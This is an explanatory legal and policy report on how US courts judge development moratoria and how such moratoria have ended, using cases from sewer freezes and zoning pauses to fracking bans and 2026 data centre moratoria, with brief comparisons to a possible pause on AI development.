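New York's courts limit moratoria to a reasonable time. The New York Department of State (2024) advises local officials in training slides that a moratorium should be relatively short, with a stated duration closely tied to the work needed. The municipality must be actively planning or drafting rules while the moratorium lasts. What counts as reasonable depends heavily on the facts, as two cases from the 1970s and the 1990s show.

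In May 1970 Maryland's health secretary, Neil Solomon, restricted new sewer connections in five river basins in the suburbs of Washington, DC, because overloaded sewers were spilling raw sewage into the rivers. Without a connection, builders generally could not build houses. Officials later extended the restrictions to more basins, and in October 1973 a group of homebuilders sued. They argued in part that the counties were using the sewers as an excuse to stop growth.

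Judge Northrop dismissed most of their case in *Smoke Rise, Inc. v. Washington Suburban San. Com'n* (1975), when the restrictions were five years old and still in force. He agreed that a moratorium must be "reasonably limited as to time" but held that the limit depends on the size of the problem. This problem involved two Maryland counties, the District of Columbia, Virginia and several federal agencies. Solomon's original orders had also required the local sewer commission to complete specific projects by set dates, including a relief sewer in one basin by the end of 1971. The governments had agreed to enlarge the region's main treatment plant from 240 million gallons a day to 309 million by 1977.

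Much of this work was late, and Northrop detailed the reasons. The commission spent four years trying to get permits to run a pipe across a federal park and an air force base. While it waited, another air force base asked to connect to one of its new plants, and the commission received most of the permits only after agreeing. A dispute over a bridge delayed another pipe, this one through Georgetown. Federal money arrived slowly because the Nixon administration had withheld funds and Congress had changed the rules for getting them.

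He was more forgiving about delays that local politicians had caused. In early 1973 Montgomery County's council chose a site for a new plant, switched to another a week later, put off the decision a week after that, and then went back to its second choice against the advice of several planning bodies. Federal regulators rejected the site, and the governor eventually chose one himself. The builders called the council's conduct an abuse of discretion, but Northrop did not count it against the moratorium. The builders won on one point. Owners paid a charge for sewers beside their land and could apply for an exemption only when the charge was first set, before the moratoria began. Northrop held that this violated due process, according to ELR's *Smoke Rise, Inc. v. Washington Suburban Sanitary Comm'n* (1975).

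The builders had relied on *Belle Harbor*, a 1973 New York case in which a city revoked approvals for new homes because the local sewers were "grossly inadequate". The city said it was making plans to consider a new system but did not say when it might build one, and the court ordered it to issue the permits. Northrop considered the lack of a timetable the critical difference. The *Belle Harbor* court also said that the city could impose a reasonable moratorium while it enlarged the sewers, but that owners could sue if it failed to fix them "with dispatch".

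Pine Plains, a small town in Dutchess County, New York, could cite no such works. It was supposed to be writing a zoning ordinance, and for nearly five years it replaced each expiring moratorium law with another. An applicant for a building permit requested a variance, or exemption. The planning board discussed the site plan at length and unanimously recommended approval, but the town board denied the request in January 1991.

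The town told the appeals court in *Mitchell v. Kemp* that the case was moot because the law in dispute had expired and the applicant would have to seek a variance under its replacement. This argument could make a rolling moratorium almost impossible to challenge, since a lawsuit often takes longer than a short moratorium. The judges rejected the argument because the same dispute was likely to recur and because the town's own delay had caused the problem. They held the expired law unconstitutional because the town had not offered "any satisfactory reasons" for taking so long, and ordered the building inspector to issue the permit.

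Other New York cases fit the same pattern. In *Duke v. Town of Huntington*, the court held that moratoria totalling a little over three years were too long. (The Department of State's slides give the length as five years.) The Long Island town had an "embryonic" plan for protecting its harbours in 1984, but by March 1991 officials had sent a draft back for rewriting and were still exchanging letters "to try and set a direction". In a 2007 decision reproduced by FindLaw, judges upheld a moratorium in the town of Kent that officials had extended twice for short periods.

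Judges in these cases allowed more time to governments that could show what they had done with the time already used. They were also more patient when outsiders had caused the delay, a distinction that Minnesota's legislature wrote into its list of reasons for an extension. The comparison between Maryland and Pine Plains is imperfect, because different courts decided the cases and sewage in a river is more urgent than an unwritten zoning code. Progress on sewers is also unusually easy to check, since engineers can measure how much sewage a plant treats. A government that froze AI development until researchers had made it safe would have a much harder time showing progress.

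### Rolling moratoria on Bainbridge Island

In 2007 the Washington State Supreme Court considered whether a city has the power to keep renewing a moratorium, and its nine justices split three ways.

Bainbridge Island is a city in Puget Sound with about 48 miles of shoreline. In August 2001 it imposed a one-year freeze on accepting most applications to build along the shore, saying it needed time to study the effects on salmon habitat and revise its shoreline plan. Two months later it narrowed the freeze to new piers, docks, floats and sea defences. In August 2002 it extended the freeze by seven months. A trial judge then ruled against the city, but his judgment was on hold during the appeal, and in 2003 the council added another year. By then the freeze covered only one harbour, according to a later appeals decision on AnyLaw.

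In *Biggers v. City of Bainbridge Island* (2007), the Supreme Court of Washington struck down the city's shoreline moratorium by 5 votes to 4. Justice J.M. Johnson and three colleagues held that the city had never had the power to impose it. They reasoned that the state controls the shoreline and had given cities only limited powers over it, which did not include moratoria. Johnson also noted that the freeze could have lasted ten years, because the city's revised plan was not legally due until December 2011, but his reasoning would have invalidated a freeze of any length.

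Justice Fairhurst and three other justices would have upheld the moratorium. She argued that cities have a general police power over their shores unless state law takes it away, and that a temporary delay in accepting applications did not conflict with the state's shoreline law. She thought the city had acted reasonably while it gathered evidence and revised its plan. Johnson complained that owners had lost land to erosion, but she pointed out that the record contained no examples of this.

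Justice Chambers therefore had the deciding vote. He agreed with Fairhurst that cities may impose shoreline moratoria, which gave that view a majority of five. But he thought this moratorium was unreasonable, because a moratorium should last "no longer than necessary to accomplish the necessary planning" by a diligent government, and he called the yearly renewals the act of "a stagnant municipal government".

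In *Biggers*, only Chambers based his decision on the rolling moratoria, though people sometimes cite the case as a ruling against them. He said little about what the city had done. During the case, officials reviewed an environmental assessment and drafted a revised plan, and in 2003 the council proposed amendments on the same night that it extended the freeze. Fairhurst concluded from this record that the city was doing its job. Judges who apply the test of visible progress can still disagree about how much progress is enough.

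Two years later, Washington's legislature settled the question for shorelines with a law that lets local governments impose moratoria for six months if they publish a detailed work plan, and renew them twice for six months each (Washington State Legislature, 2009). If a city finishes its new shoreline plan and sends it to the state for approval while a moratorium is in force, the moratorium continues until the state decides or six months have passed, whichever comes first.

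## What besides its length decides whether a moratorium survives in court?

A court can strike down a moratorium for reasons other than its length, even within weeks of its adoption. A property owner may argue that the government had no power to impose it, skipped a legally required step, aimed it at one project, or had no real problem to solve. An owner who has already started building can also argue that, even if the moratorium is valid, it cannot apply to that building.

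### Power and procedure

On 12 May 2026 the commissioners of Hill County, Texas, voted three to two to stop construction of data centres. Two weeks later, a developer with contracts to buy more than 800 acres there for a 1,235-megawatt data centre sued. In its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the company called the moratorium "illegal under clearly established Texas law" and sought $100 million in damages. Texas counties, unlike Texas cities, generally have no zoning power, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. On 4 June the commissioners replaced the moratorium with a checklist of requirements for developers, Goldenstein (2026) reported in *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*. The company later dropped its suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees, so no judge ruled on whether the county had the power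 to impose the moratorium.

Logan County, Illinois, also lost a moratorium without a court ruling. The county board approved one for 12 months in May 2026, and the local state's attorney then declared it invalid, according to *Data center moratorium declared invalid* (Olsen, 2026).

A government does not always need a statute that mentions moratoria. Minnesota law in the early 1970s expressly let counties impose them but did not mention towns. In *Almquist v. Town of Marshan* (1976), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that towns could impose them under their general police power, because the legislature had not indicated otherwise. The legislature gave towns the power by statute on the day of the decision. The court cited a 1975 Massachusetts decision that had inferred the power from a general zoning law. Hill County would have found this argument harder to use, because a Minnesota town that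 freezes building is protecting its power to zone, which a Texas county generally doesn't have. Even a city with zoning power can be found to lack the authority to impose a moratorium, as four of the nine justices concluded in the Bainbridge Island case.

A government with the power to impose a moratorium must also follow the steps the law prescribes. Imperial County, in southern California, adopted a 45-day data centre moratorium in June 2026 and extended it in July by ten months and 15 days (Imperial County, 2026). A company planning what would be the state's largest data centre sued. State law required the county to find that new permits would create a current and immediate threat. In *Imperial Valley Comp. Mfg., LLC v. County of Imperial* (2026), Judge Jones of the county's Superior Court decided that neither ordinance met that requirement.

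In the first ordinance, the county found only that permits "may result" in development that conflicted with rules it was considering. It used firmer wording in the second, and Jones accepted that construction was imminent. But the county still referred to "concerns regarding adverse effects" without naming any effect. Jones held that a conflict with rules still under study does not by itself threaten anyone's health, safety or welfare.

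Jones contrasted this with an emergency ordinance from Sutter County that a court upheld in 1997. Sutter's board had explained that certain development agreements were about to take effect and could transform the county before voters had a chance to act. If Imperial County had stated comparable facts, Jones wrote, he would not have reweighed them or decided whether they were true. Imperial County therefore lost because it was vague, which is fairly easy to fix, unlike Hill County's lack of zoning power. Officials said they were drafting a new moratorium to meet the court's concerns (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). On 6 October the supervisors voted to reinstate the freeze (Suzuki, 2026, *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers*).

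### Purpose and good faith

Earle Almquist owned 750 acres of farmland in Marshan, a rural township in Minnesota. In March 1972 he asked the town to let him divide about 80 of them into 26 lots for houses. The zoning allowed houses on lots of that size if the town granted a special permit. Over the next seven months he met the planning commission and the town board three times each, and he revised his plan until the board had no further objections. When he presented his application on 17 October, the board left it undecided and stopped all development in the township for six months so that county planners could help it write a comprehensive plan. The town finished the plan eight months later, and its new zoning required ten acres for each house on farmable land.

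The trial judge found that the board had acted arbitrarily, but the Minnesota Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a moratorium is valid if the town:

- adopts it in good faith;
- does not discriminate;
- limits its duration;
- uses it to develop a comprehensive zoning plan; and
- acts promptly to adopt that plan.

Justice Otis thought that the board had shown good faith. Its members had no expertise in planning, they had proposals from four developers to consider, and a county planner had recommended the freeze. Justice Kelly dissented. He pointed out that the board had known for months what Almquist wanted, and he thought the evidence supported the trial judge's finding that the board had acted arbitrarily against Almquist.

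Judges can't observe good faith directly. Two later Minnesota cases, each about a business that local officials did not want, show what evidence judges look at instead.

In *Medical Services v. City of Savage* (1992), the Minnesota Court of Appeals struck down a moratorium, holding that a city may not arbitrarily use one "to delay or prevent a single project". Medical Services wanted to build a plant in Savage to process infectious waste, and the city had known of the plan since 1989. In March 1991 the council ended the company's permit application because the city attorney thought that no part of the zoning code covered such a plant. In June the council voted down an amendment that would have covered it, and the company sued eleven days later. In August, after a closed meeting about the lawsuit, the council imposed a moratorium on permits in industrial zones and ordered a study. The company's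 plant was the only pending project affected.

In June 2007 a pawnbroking chain, Pawn America, applied for the second of the two pawnshop licences allowed by St. Louis Park, a suburb of Minneapolis. An official told the company in July that "[e]verything looks great for the license". In September the neighbours found out and complained. The mayor told the council, "Figure out a way to say 'no.'" The city attorney said that the zoning permitted a pawnshop on the site, but suggested that the council could impose a moratorium while it studied the subject. On 1 October the council ordered a study and imposed a moratorium, then rushed to publish the ordinance in the newspaper so that it would take effect before the company's purchase of the site closed.

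In *Pawn America Minnesota, LLC v. City of St. Louis Park* (2010), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the city's moratorium. It accepted that Pawn America's application had prompted the moratorium, and that one of the council's aims was to stop this shop for the time being. But the council had acted within about ten days of hearing of the plan, before the company sued, and it had frozen new pawnshops throughout the city. City staff then carried out the study, comparing the rules of 13 nearby cities, visiting pawnshops and reviewing police data, and wrote a 21-page report by early December. In February the council adopted permanent rules based on the report, including a ban on pawnshops within 350 feet of residential land, which ruled out Pawn America's site.

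The company also argued that the council should have authorised the study before it adopted the moratorium, as the state's statute seemed to require. The court held that doing both in one motion was enough. The Minnesota Court of Appeals (1996) had similarly not required Danville Township to settle the details of its study before adopting a freeze prompted by one project.

The two companies' cases differ mainly in what officials did and when. Savage delayed for nearly two years and ordered a study only after the company sued, while St. Louis Park began its study at once and finished in four months. The Minnesota Supreme Court defined good faith as action that is not arbitrary or capricious, and declined to apply a higher standard. It warned that the result "might very well" have been different if St. Louis Park had adopted its rules without a study.

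This is a lenient test, because a council that wants to block one business can do so lawfully if it also does some real planning. A dissenting judge in the lower appeals court thought the study was just a guise. But towns often discover that their rules are out of date only when somebody proposes something new, and they could not respond if courts struck down every moratorium prompted by an application. The test also works better once the study is finished. By 2010 the justices could read the report, but a judge who hears a challenge in the first month has only the council's promise to write one.

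### Necessity and progress

In Minnesota, a town's need for time to plan was enough to justify a moratorium, but New York's courts have sometimes required an emergency. They usually start from *Belle Harbor*, the sewer case that Maryland's homebuilders relied on. The builders cited an order requiring New York City to reissue its approvals, but New York's highest court had reversed that order in December 1974.

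The dispute was over a four-storey nursing home. City and state agencies approved the plans in the summer of 1972, and residents worried about the sewers went to court to stop the final permit. The city defended the project and won. After more complaints about sewage backing up, the city inspected the pipes, which dated from 1889 and were six inches wide when they should have been eight. It then revoked its approvals. The company suspected that the city had given in to the neighbours and was stalling until it could change the zoning.

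In *Belle Harbor Realty Corp. v. Kerr* (1974), the New York Court of Appeals held that a city using its general police power to restrict development must prove that it is responding to "a dire necessity", that its action is reasonably calculated to relieve or prevent the crisis, and that it is already taking steps to fix the problem. A city may not use the power "solely as a pretext to assuage strident community opposition". The court did not decide whether New York City had done so, but gave the company 30 days to begin a new proceeding on that question.

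Wachtler distinguished an earlier case that the village of South Nyack had lost. The village had banned new apartment buildings, supposedly because of sewage pollution, but its sewer system was running at only 75 per cent of capacity. It was using its zoning power to avoid complying with state and county efforts against pollution. In *Charles v. Diamond*, a New York court applied the three-part test to a sewer problem that the authorities did not expect to fix until 1980. It held that such a long delay is justifiable only if the repairs are very large, the restriction is meant to relieve a crisis and the work is under way. Even then, the government may not put the burden on particular owners.

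New York's courts have not clearly separated sewer cases like these from cases in which a town freezes building to rewrite its zoning, so a town that is rezoning may not face an easier test. In *Matter of Stewart Hill, LLC v Town of New Windsor* (2026), the Appellate Division, Second Department, an intermediate appeals court, stated that a moratorium is valid if it is reasonably designed to halt development while a town considers new zoning. In the next sentence, it required the moratorium to be a limited response to "a genuine crisis or emergency". A town lawyer in New York would be wise to prepare evidence that a moratorium meets both standards.

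The difference between the states matters to anyone whose main reason for wanting a pause is that the rules are not ready. That reason was enough in Marshan but failed in Imperial County, where the judge wanted to know what harm the buildings would do.

### Builders who have already started

An owner with a vested right can finish a project even if the moratorium is valid. California law sets a strict standard for how far a project must have progressed before that right vests.

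Avco, a developer, was building a planned community at Laguna Niguel in Orange County. The county had approved a subdivision map and rough grading for one 74-acre tract, and Avco was putting in roads, storm drains and utilities there. On 1 February 1973 a new state law began to require a coastal commission permit for any development near the shore. By then Avco had spent about $2.1 million on the tract and owed another $740,000. It was losing over $7,000 a day because it could not build. But it had not applied for a building permit, and under the county's code it could not get one until it had finished grading.

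In *Avco Community Developers, Inc. v. South Coast Regional Com* (1976), the California Supreme Court unanimously held that Avco had no right to put up buildings that the county had never seen plans for, because it had relied only on permits to grade land and lay pipes. The court agreed with the trial judge, who had ruled against Avco even though he thought fairness favoured it. Justice Mosk also worried that if roads and drains were enough to secure a right to build, the owner of a tract subdivided decades ago could ignore every zoning law passed since.

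In an earlier case under the same coastal law, a builder who had a building permit and had done substantial work before the deadline did not need the commission's permission. A California developer who has spent millions on preparation can therefore be in a weaker position than one who has a permit and a modest building under construction.

Minnesota's courts look at hardship instead. The Minnesota Supreme Court sent Almquist's case back for a trial on whether the moratorium had caused him "substantial prejudice", but warned that the $3,000 he had spent on surveying was not enough. A year earlier, it had found that $80,000 spent on a $275,000 resort was not enough either. Almquist had lost months to the town's slow procedures, but the court did not treat his patience or the town's delays as reasons to rule for him.

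Developers are now making these arguments about data centres. In North Carolina, ECO TIP West sued over Chatham County's moratorium, alleging that it had spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt site. According to WilmerHale, the company relied on a county zoning permit confirming that a data centre was allowed there, and claims a vested right under a state statute. A developer must also be clear about which right it claims. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one challenge partly because the developer had described its property interest inconsistently, but left the developer free to sue again, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*.

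### Exemptions and hardship waivers

Most governments write exceptions into a moratorium without waiting for a court to require them. Marshan's freeze allowed repairs, alterations and building on land that owners had already developed or divided into lots. Other moratoria, like Plattsburgh's 2026 draft, let owners apply for a waiver for extraordinary hardship.

Waiver provisions protect a moratorium in two ways. If a freeze would cause an owner substantial prejudice, Minnesota's courts will require the town to exempt that owner or pay damages, so granting waivers to the worst-affected owners removes the plaintiffs most likely to win. A waiver procedure may also delay suits by other owners. The Minnesota Court of Appeals noted in the Savage case that owners must generally exhaust local remedies before suing, unless doing so would be futile. A town that rejects every application would therefore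 lose this benefit.

A badly drawn exemption can give an owner grounds to sue. In 2017 the owners of 120 acres in New Windsor, New York, applied to build a business park. Two years later the planning board issued a "negative declaration", a finding under state law that the project would not significantly harm the environment. In February 2020 the town froze development approvals but exempted subdivisions that already had a negative declaration. The business park had one too, but its owners had applied for approval of a site plan, not a subdivision. In March 2026 the Appellate Division, Second Department, found no rational basis for the distinction and held that the business park was also exempt.

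Mendocino County, California, may have taken a similar risk. In October 2026 its supervisors extended a data centre moratorium to 2028 but exempted projects under 3 megawatts, a threshold they had worked out over lunch. Maureen Mulheren, the only supervisor to vote no, called the threshold "not fully developed" (Coryell, 2026, *Mendocino County supervisors extend data center moratorium to 2028*). New York's decision doesn't bind a California court, but a developer whose project was just over the threshold would probably ask why the county chose 3 megawatts.

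Some people object that every exemption weakens the pause. Officials usually exempt the projects that are furthest along, which are also the most likely to be built before the new rules arrive. Residents of Orangetown complained about this when their town exempted a second data centre. An exemption for anyone who reaches a certain stage by a future date would also encourage a rush to reach it. In a 1932 case quoted in the guide *NYS land use moratoria*, a federal court feared a similar "race of diligence between property owners" if cities could not freeze building while they planned.

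The usual reply is that a town loses little by exempting projects that a court would protect anyway, and may lose the whole moratorium if it refuses. The town can also prevent a rush to qualify by choosing a cut-off date that has already passed. New Windsor did this well by exempting only declarations issued before it introduced the law. The reply is convincing for a builder with a permit and a half-finished building. It is weaker for projects that have no vested right, and weaker still where a few large projects make up most of what the government wants to stop. If a town expects only two data centres and exempts one, its moratorium covers only half of what it was meant to stop. An AI pause that exempted every training run already under way could have the same problem, because only a few companies train the most capable models.

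### Features that courts reward

- The government already has power over the activity that it wants to stop, as Marshan did and Hill County probably did not.
- Officials name the harm that new permits would cause. Sutter County did this, and Imperial County did not.
- The council starts its study with the freeze, before anyone sues, and finishes it promptly. This saved St. Louis Park, while Savage's late start helped to sink its moratorium.
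- If the reason is an emergency, the government is already working to end it, as *Belle Harbor* requires.
- Builders who have relied on a permit can finish, but money spent on preparation doesn't exempt a project by itself (*Avco*).
- Exemptions treat similar projects alike, which New Windsor's did not.

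## What follows when a moratorium ends?

Short local moratoria usually seem to end with the new rules that officials said they wanted. The best evidence is a survey of every city and county in North Carolina, which the state university's School of Government conducted in the winter of 2008–09. *Development Moratoria* (Owens 2009) reports that 347 of the 647 replied, and that 56 of those had adopted or extended a moratorium since September 2005. Of the 52 that gave details of their most recent moratorium, 32 (62 per cent) had adopted or amended a development ordinance during it or because of it, 14 had adopted or amended a plan, and seven (13 per cent) had done nothing.

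Thirty-six of the 52 moratoria lasted six months or less, including extensions, and the longest lasted 22 months. Fifteen councils extended theirs, typically by two or three months.

North Carolina may have done better than other states because a law it passed in 2005 requires a council to set an end date for any moratorium and publish a schedule of the work it will do. The law also bars the council from extending a moratorium unless it has taken "all reasonable and feasible steps" to deal with the original problem. The officials who answered the survey were also describing their own work. Owens counted new ordinances without asking how strict they were or whether they helped, which only individual cases can show.

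### Rules that outlast the freeze

Petaluma, a city about 40 miles north of San Francisco, had 24,870 people in 1970 and was attracting commuters. Builders completed 891 homes there in 1971, up from 358 in 1969. Early in 1971 the council froze construction and zoning changes while it studied the city's growth. The city sent questionnaires to about 10,000 residents, and a great majority of those who replied wanted fewer newcomers, according to the federal district court's decision in *Construction Ind. Ass'n of Sonoma Cty. v. City of Petaluma* (N.D. Cal. 1974).

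The council adopted its new rules, the Petaluma Plan, in 1972. For five years the city would allow about 500 new homes a year in projects of five homes or more. Builders competed for permits under a points system that rewarded good design, recreational facilities and cheaper housing. The council also wanted about half the homes to be in multi-family buildings, in a city where 88 per cent of the previous decade's permits had been for detached houses.

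Builders sued over Petaluma's limit on new housing, and the trial judge struck it down because it interfered with people's right to travel and settle where they liked. He also rejected the city's claim that it was protecting its water and sewers, which he called an excuse invented afterwards. The Ninth Circuit reversed him in August 1975, in *Construction Industry Association of Sonoma County v. City of Petaluma*. Judge Choy held that the builders could not sue over other people's right to travel, and that a city may legitimately want to keep its small-town character. He added that the decision was not "a permanent endorsement of the Plan".

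The limit did not end after five years. The trial judge had expected this, because the city had contracted for only enough water to supply 55,000 people through 1990, roughly the population it would reach by then at 500 homes a year. The City of Petaluma's *Findings* (1988) describe the system as "in continuous operation" since 1972, by then allowing an average of 500 homes a year and a maximum of 1,000 in any one year.

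Petaluma's limit of 500 homes a year later stopped having much effect. The City of Petaluma's *2015-2023 Housing Element* (2014), its official housing plan, describes the programme as "hardly mentioned" by planners and puts growth since 2000 at about half a per cent a year. According to the city's *2023-2031 Housing Element* (2023), builders now rarely take out close to 500 permits a year. The limit therefore can't explain today's slow growth, but it probably did restrict building in the 1970s, when demand was well above 500 homes. Measuring only the 1971 freeze would miss most of what the city did.

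Ramapo, a suburb of New York City, also went from a temporary freeze to a much longer restriction. In the 1960s, while the town worked on a master plan, an interim law barred building permits wherever the plan might change the zoning. Owners challenged that law in *Rubin v. McAlevey*. In 1969 the town began requiring a special permit to divide land for housing, which it would grant only if enough roads, sewers, drains, parks and firehouses were in place nearby. The town committed to providing these everywhere over 18 years, so some owners might have to wait until 1987.

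*'Golden' Anniversary* (Nolon, 2002) describes how the town of Ramapo softened its postponement of development. Developers could build the missing roads and sewers themselves, owners could secure a right to build at a later date, and those who had to wait for years could get property tax relief. The New York Court of Appeals upheld the scheme in *Golden v. Planning Board of Ramapo* (1972). It called postponing development "inherently suspect", but accepted it because Ramapo was trying to absorb growth in stages rather than keep its population where it was.

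Ramapo became famous, but what happened in the town afterward drew little attention. By Nolon's count, more than 100 major court decisions and 150 law articles had discussed the ruling by 2002. His own article is about the ruling's influence on the law, and he does not mention whether the town built the roads and sewers on time.

East Wenatchee, a city in Washington State, followed a more ordinary course. It imposed interim controls on cryptocurrency mining in March 2018, the same month as Plattsburgh, over concerns about electricity demand and fires, and extended them in November for a year. The city held public workshops and consulted the local electricity utility, then in 2019 adopted permanent standards on where mines could go, how much noise they could make and whether the grid could supply them. In *Moratorium Nation*, a survey of 222 moratoria on data centres, renewable energy and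 batteries, Bommarito (2026) considers this the clearest success in his data.

Some towns followed a moratorium with permanent restrictions on one kind of business, short of a ban. Easton in Maryland, Bennington in Vermont and Bellingham in Washington all imposed moratoria and then limited large stores, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Development Moratoriums*.

### When a pause becomes a ban

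In 2003, Hillsborough, North Carolina, suspended new asphalt plants after someone applied to build one. Before the moratorium expired, the town banned asphalt plants throughout its jurisdiction and dropped the application. A court later ordered the town to decide the application under the rules in force at the time of filing. Owens reports that the town settled by paying the applicant, who withdrew. Tahoe's 1987 plan likewise left owners of sensitive land unable to build.

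New York and Maryland both paused hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, and later banned it. Fracking releases gas from rock by pumping in fluid at high pressure. The Marcellus Shale, a large gas-bearing formation, lies under New York and western Maryland, and also under Pennsylvania and West Virginia, which allow fracking.

New York withheld permits for high-volume fracking while its environment department reviewed the likely effects. The department had studied gas drilling in 1992, but companies were now combining high-volume fracking with horizontal wells and drilling several wells from one site. The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *Final Supplemental Generic Environmental Impact Statement* (2015) concluded that these changes brought significant new impacts. The review took nearly seven years and drew more than 260,000 public comments, according to Babst Calland's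 *New York Formally Bans High-Volume Hydraulic Fracturing to Develop Marcellus Shale*.

On 29 June 2015 the department prohibited high-volume fracking. It found "no feasible or prudent alternatives" that would adequately limit the harm and address the scientific uncertainties and health risks (quoted in Batikov 2015, *NY Finalizes Environmental Impact Statement Prohibiting HF*). The department did not claim to have measured how much harm fracking would do. An article in the National Law Review criticized its "somewhat vague assertions of unquantified public health risk".

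The criticism is a fair description, though a regulator may reasonably refuse to permit something because it does not know the risks. The review began because the effects were unknown, and after nearly seven years of study, the remaining uncertainty became a reason for a permanent ban. An AI pause meant to last until researchers understand the risks could also end in a permanent ban if they still disagree when it is time to decide.

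It is hard to know how much the studies mattered. The state announced the ban at a meeting of the governor's cabinet in late 2014, months before the department published its final review in May 2015. By then, the National Law Review argued, the formal decision was a "fait accompli". The long review kept the industry out until the governor was ready to decide, but he might have reached the same decision after a shorter one.

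Maryland was at first more willing to regulate fracking. In 2011 Governor Martin O'Malley set up a commission to study the industry and in effect halted it in the meantime. The resulting draft rules would have kept wells out of some places and addressed air pollution and contaminated drinking water, according to ATTN, but they stalled under his successor, Larry Hogan. In 2015 legislators proposed an eight-year moratorium, then cut it to two years (Scanlon, 2015, *Maryland Might Ban Fracking for 2 Years*). Hogan let it become law without signing it.

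The new law barred fracking permits until 1 October 2017 and required the state's environment department to adopt rules by October 2016. According to the Maryland General Assembly, the department published a set in November 2016, but a legislative committee put the rules on hold the next month to study them. This was the second set Maryland had drafted, and the state used neither.

Legislators then had to decide what to do before the moratorium ran out. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Hogan had proposed strict regulation, while the Senate's president suggested a longer moratorium and a non-binding referendum. In March 2017 Hogan backed a ban instead. Both chambers passed one by large majorities, and he signed it on 4 April, according to the Associated Press (2017). The ban was due to take effect in October, as the moratorium ended.

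Several other things had changed since 2011. Maryland had a new governor, who changed his mind. Campaigners had spent more than five years working for a ban, and New York had shown that a state with gas reserves could adopt one. The moratorium helped more modestly, by giving legislators a deadline and ensuring that no company was fracking in Maryland when they voted. A ban would therefore not close any working wells, whereas in Pennsylvania it would have shut down an existing industry.

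### Expiry and repeal

For 26 years, Congress blocked oil and gas development off much of the American coast through riders, clauses attached to the Interior Department's annual spending bill. The riders forbade the department to spend money on leasing the seabed but left its legal power to do so intact. Congress passed the first for the 1982 budget and had to renew the ban every year, because each rider lasted only a year. By the end, the riders covered nearly 86 per cent of the outer continental shelf, the offshore seabed under federal control, according to the briefing *Appropriations Riders Blocking Development of OCS and Oil Shale Resources* (2008).

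The last riders expired on 30 September 2008, after high petrol prices had increased the pressure to let them lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Development on Federal Lands and the Outer Continental Shelf*, oil prices nearly doubled to a record that year, then fell below $40 a barrel by the end of December. The lapse therefore had more to do with fuel prices than with anything Congress had learned about drilling. A moratorium that Congress must renew every year can last for decades and still lapse because it becomes unpopular in a single year.

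When the riders lapsed, companies did not gain access to the whole shelf. The Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf* notes that a presidential ban also covered offshore areas from 1990, but that ban had also ended by September 2008. *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development* (Hagerty, 2010) points out that some areas remained closed to leasing and drilling even after both ended. A company waiting for a freeze to end therefore needs to know which other restrictions would still apply.

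The lapse of a local moratorium attracts far less notice. Douglas and Troup counties in Georgia each adopted a 90-day data centre moratorium in 2025. Bommarito found no replacement rules for either and concluded that both appear to have simply expired. Ridgeland, Mississippi, studied its hotel industry during a 180-day moratorium in 2017, and its aldermen approved two new hotels after the moratorium expired, the Northside Sun reported. Dagsboro, Delaware, resumed taking applications when its one-year freeze ended in 2026.

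A moratorium that expires without new rules has failed if officials did no work or could not agree on what to do. But a council may also study a problem and decide that its existing rules are good enough. Ridgeland at least did a study. The expiry alone does not show whether officials wasted the time; one would also need to know what they concluded.

Governments can also repeal a moratorium early for different reasons. Plattsburgh lifted its 2018 freeze early because it had written its rules, while Hill County, Texas, withdrew its data centre moratorium because a developer had sued.

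Ending a moratorium doesn't always bring back the project it stopped. Iredell County, North Carolina, imposed a 60-day moratorium on building permits after a company applied to open a quarry. A court ruled for the company because the county had not given proper notice, but by then the company had let its option to buy the land expire. Nobody built a quarry there, and the county later zoned all its land. A two-month freeze can permanently stop a project if the developer's financing or land contract expires before the project can go ahead.

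### Announced and actual lengths

| Moratorium | Announced length | Actual length | Extensions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petaluma, limit on new homes, 1972 | 5 years | At least 16 years | Continued with revised limits | Still in force in 1988; builders now rarely reach 500 homes |
| Ramapo, phased development, 1969 | Up to 18 years | Not established | Not established | Upheld in court in 1972 |
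| East Wenatchee, cryptocurrency mines, 2018 | Not established | Up to 20 months | One, of 12 months | Permanent standards |
| Plattsburgh, cryptocurrency mines, 2018 | Up to 18 months | Nearly 1 year | None | New rules, then early repeal |
| New York, fracking, 2008 | Until the review was finished | Nearly 7 years | No fixed term to extend | Permanent ban |
| Maryland, fracking, 2015 | 2 years | 2 years, after an informal halt from 2011 | None | Permanent ban |
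| Federal offshore drilling, from 1982 | 1 year at a time | 26 years | Yearly | Expired |
| Ridgeland, hotels, 2017 | 180 days | Apparently 180 days | None reported | Expired; city approved two hotels |
| Dagsboro, new developments, 2025 | 1 year | 1 year | None | Expired; applications resumed |
| Douglas and Troup counties, data centres, 2025 | 90 days each | Apparently 90 days | None found | Apparently expired without new rules |

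These cases are not a representative sample, and there seems to be no national study that follows moratoria from adoption to their end and counts the outcomes. Economists have mostly studied how moratoria affect construction rather than how they end. *The effects of moratoria on residential development* (Bento, Towe and Geoghegan, 2007) estimates that a policy in Howard County, Maryland, which holds back building where public facilities are inadequate, reduced new housing by about 355 homes over two years. Shen (2024) studied how Californian building moratoria prompted by water shortages affected housing supply and prices.

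Law reports and newspapers overrepresent long moratoria. If the towns in a state adopted ten six-month moratoria and one five-year moratorium every year, only one in eleven would be long. But on a typical day five of each would be in force, so a journalist who counted current moratoria would conclude that half last five years. If property owners were equally likely to sue on any day that a moratorium was in force, half of the lawsuits would also be about the long ones.

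Court cases probably overrepresent long moratoria. An owner facing a six-month delay has little reason to pay for a lawsuit that may outlast it, while one who has waited three years has lost much more. Only five of the 52 North Carolina moratoria went to court. When the survey closed, judges had decided three of the cases, upholding two moratoria and striking down one. The freezes of about five years in Maryland and Pine Plains therefore show what judges will tolerate, but are a poor guide to how long a moratorium usually lasts.

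Quiet lapses are hard to find because a council can let a moratorium expire without doing anything. To adopt one, it has to publish a notice, hold a vote and pass an ordinance or resolution, and a reporter often attends. Even with about 4,400 original documents, Bommarito could not be certain about Douglas and Troup counties. He also found 17 extensions among 98 moratoria, a lower rate than in North Carolina, but many of those moratoria were only a few months old, too new to have needed an extension.

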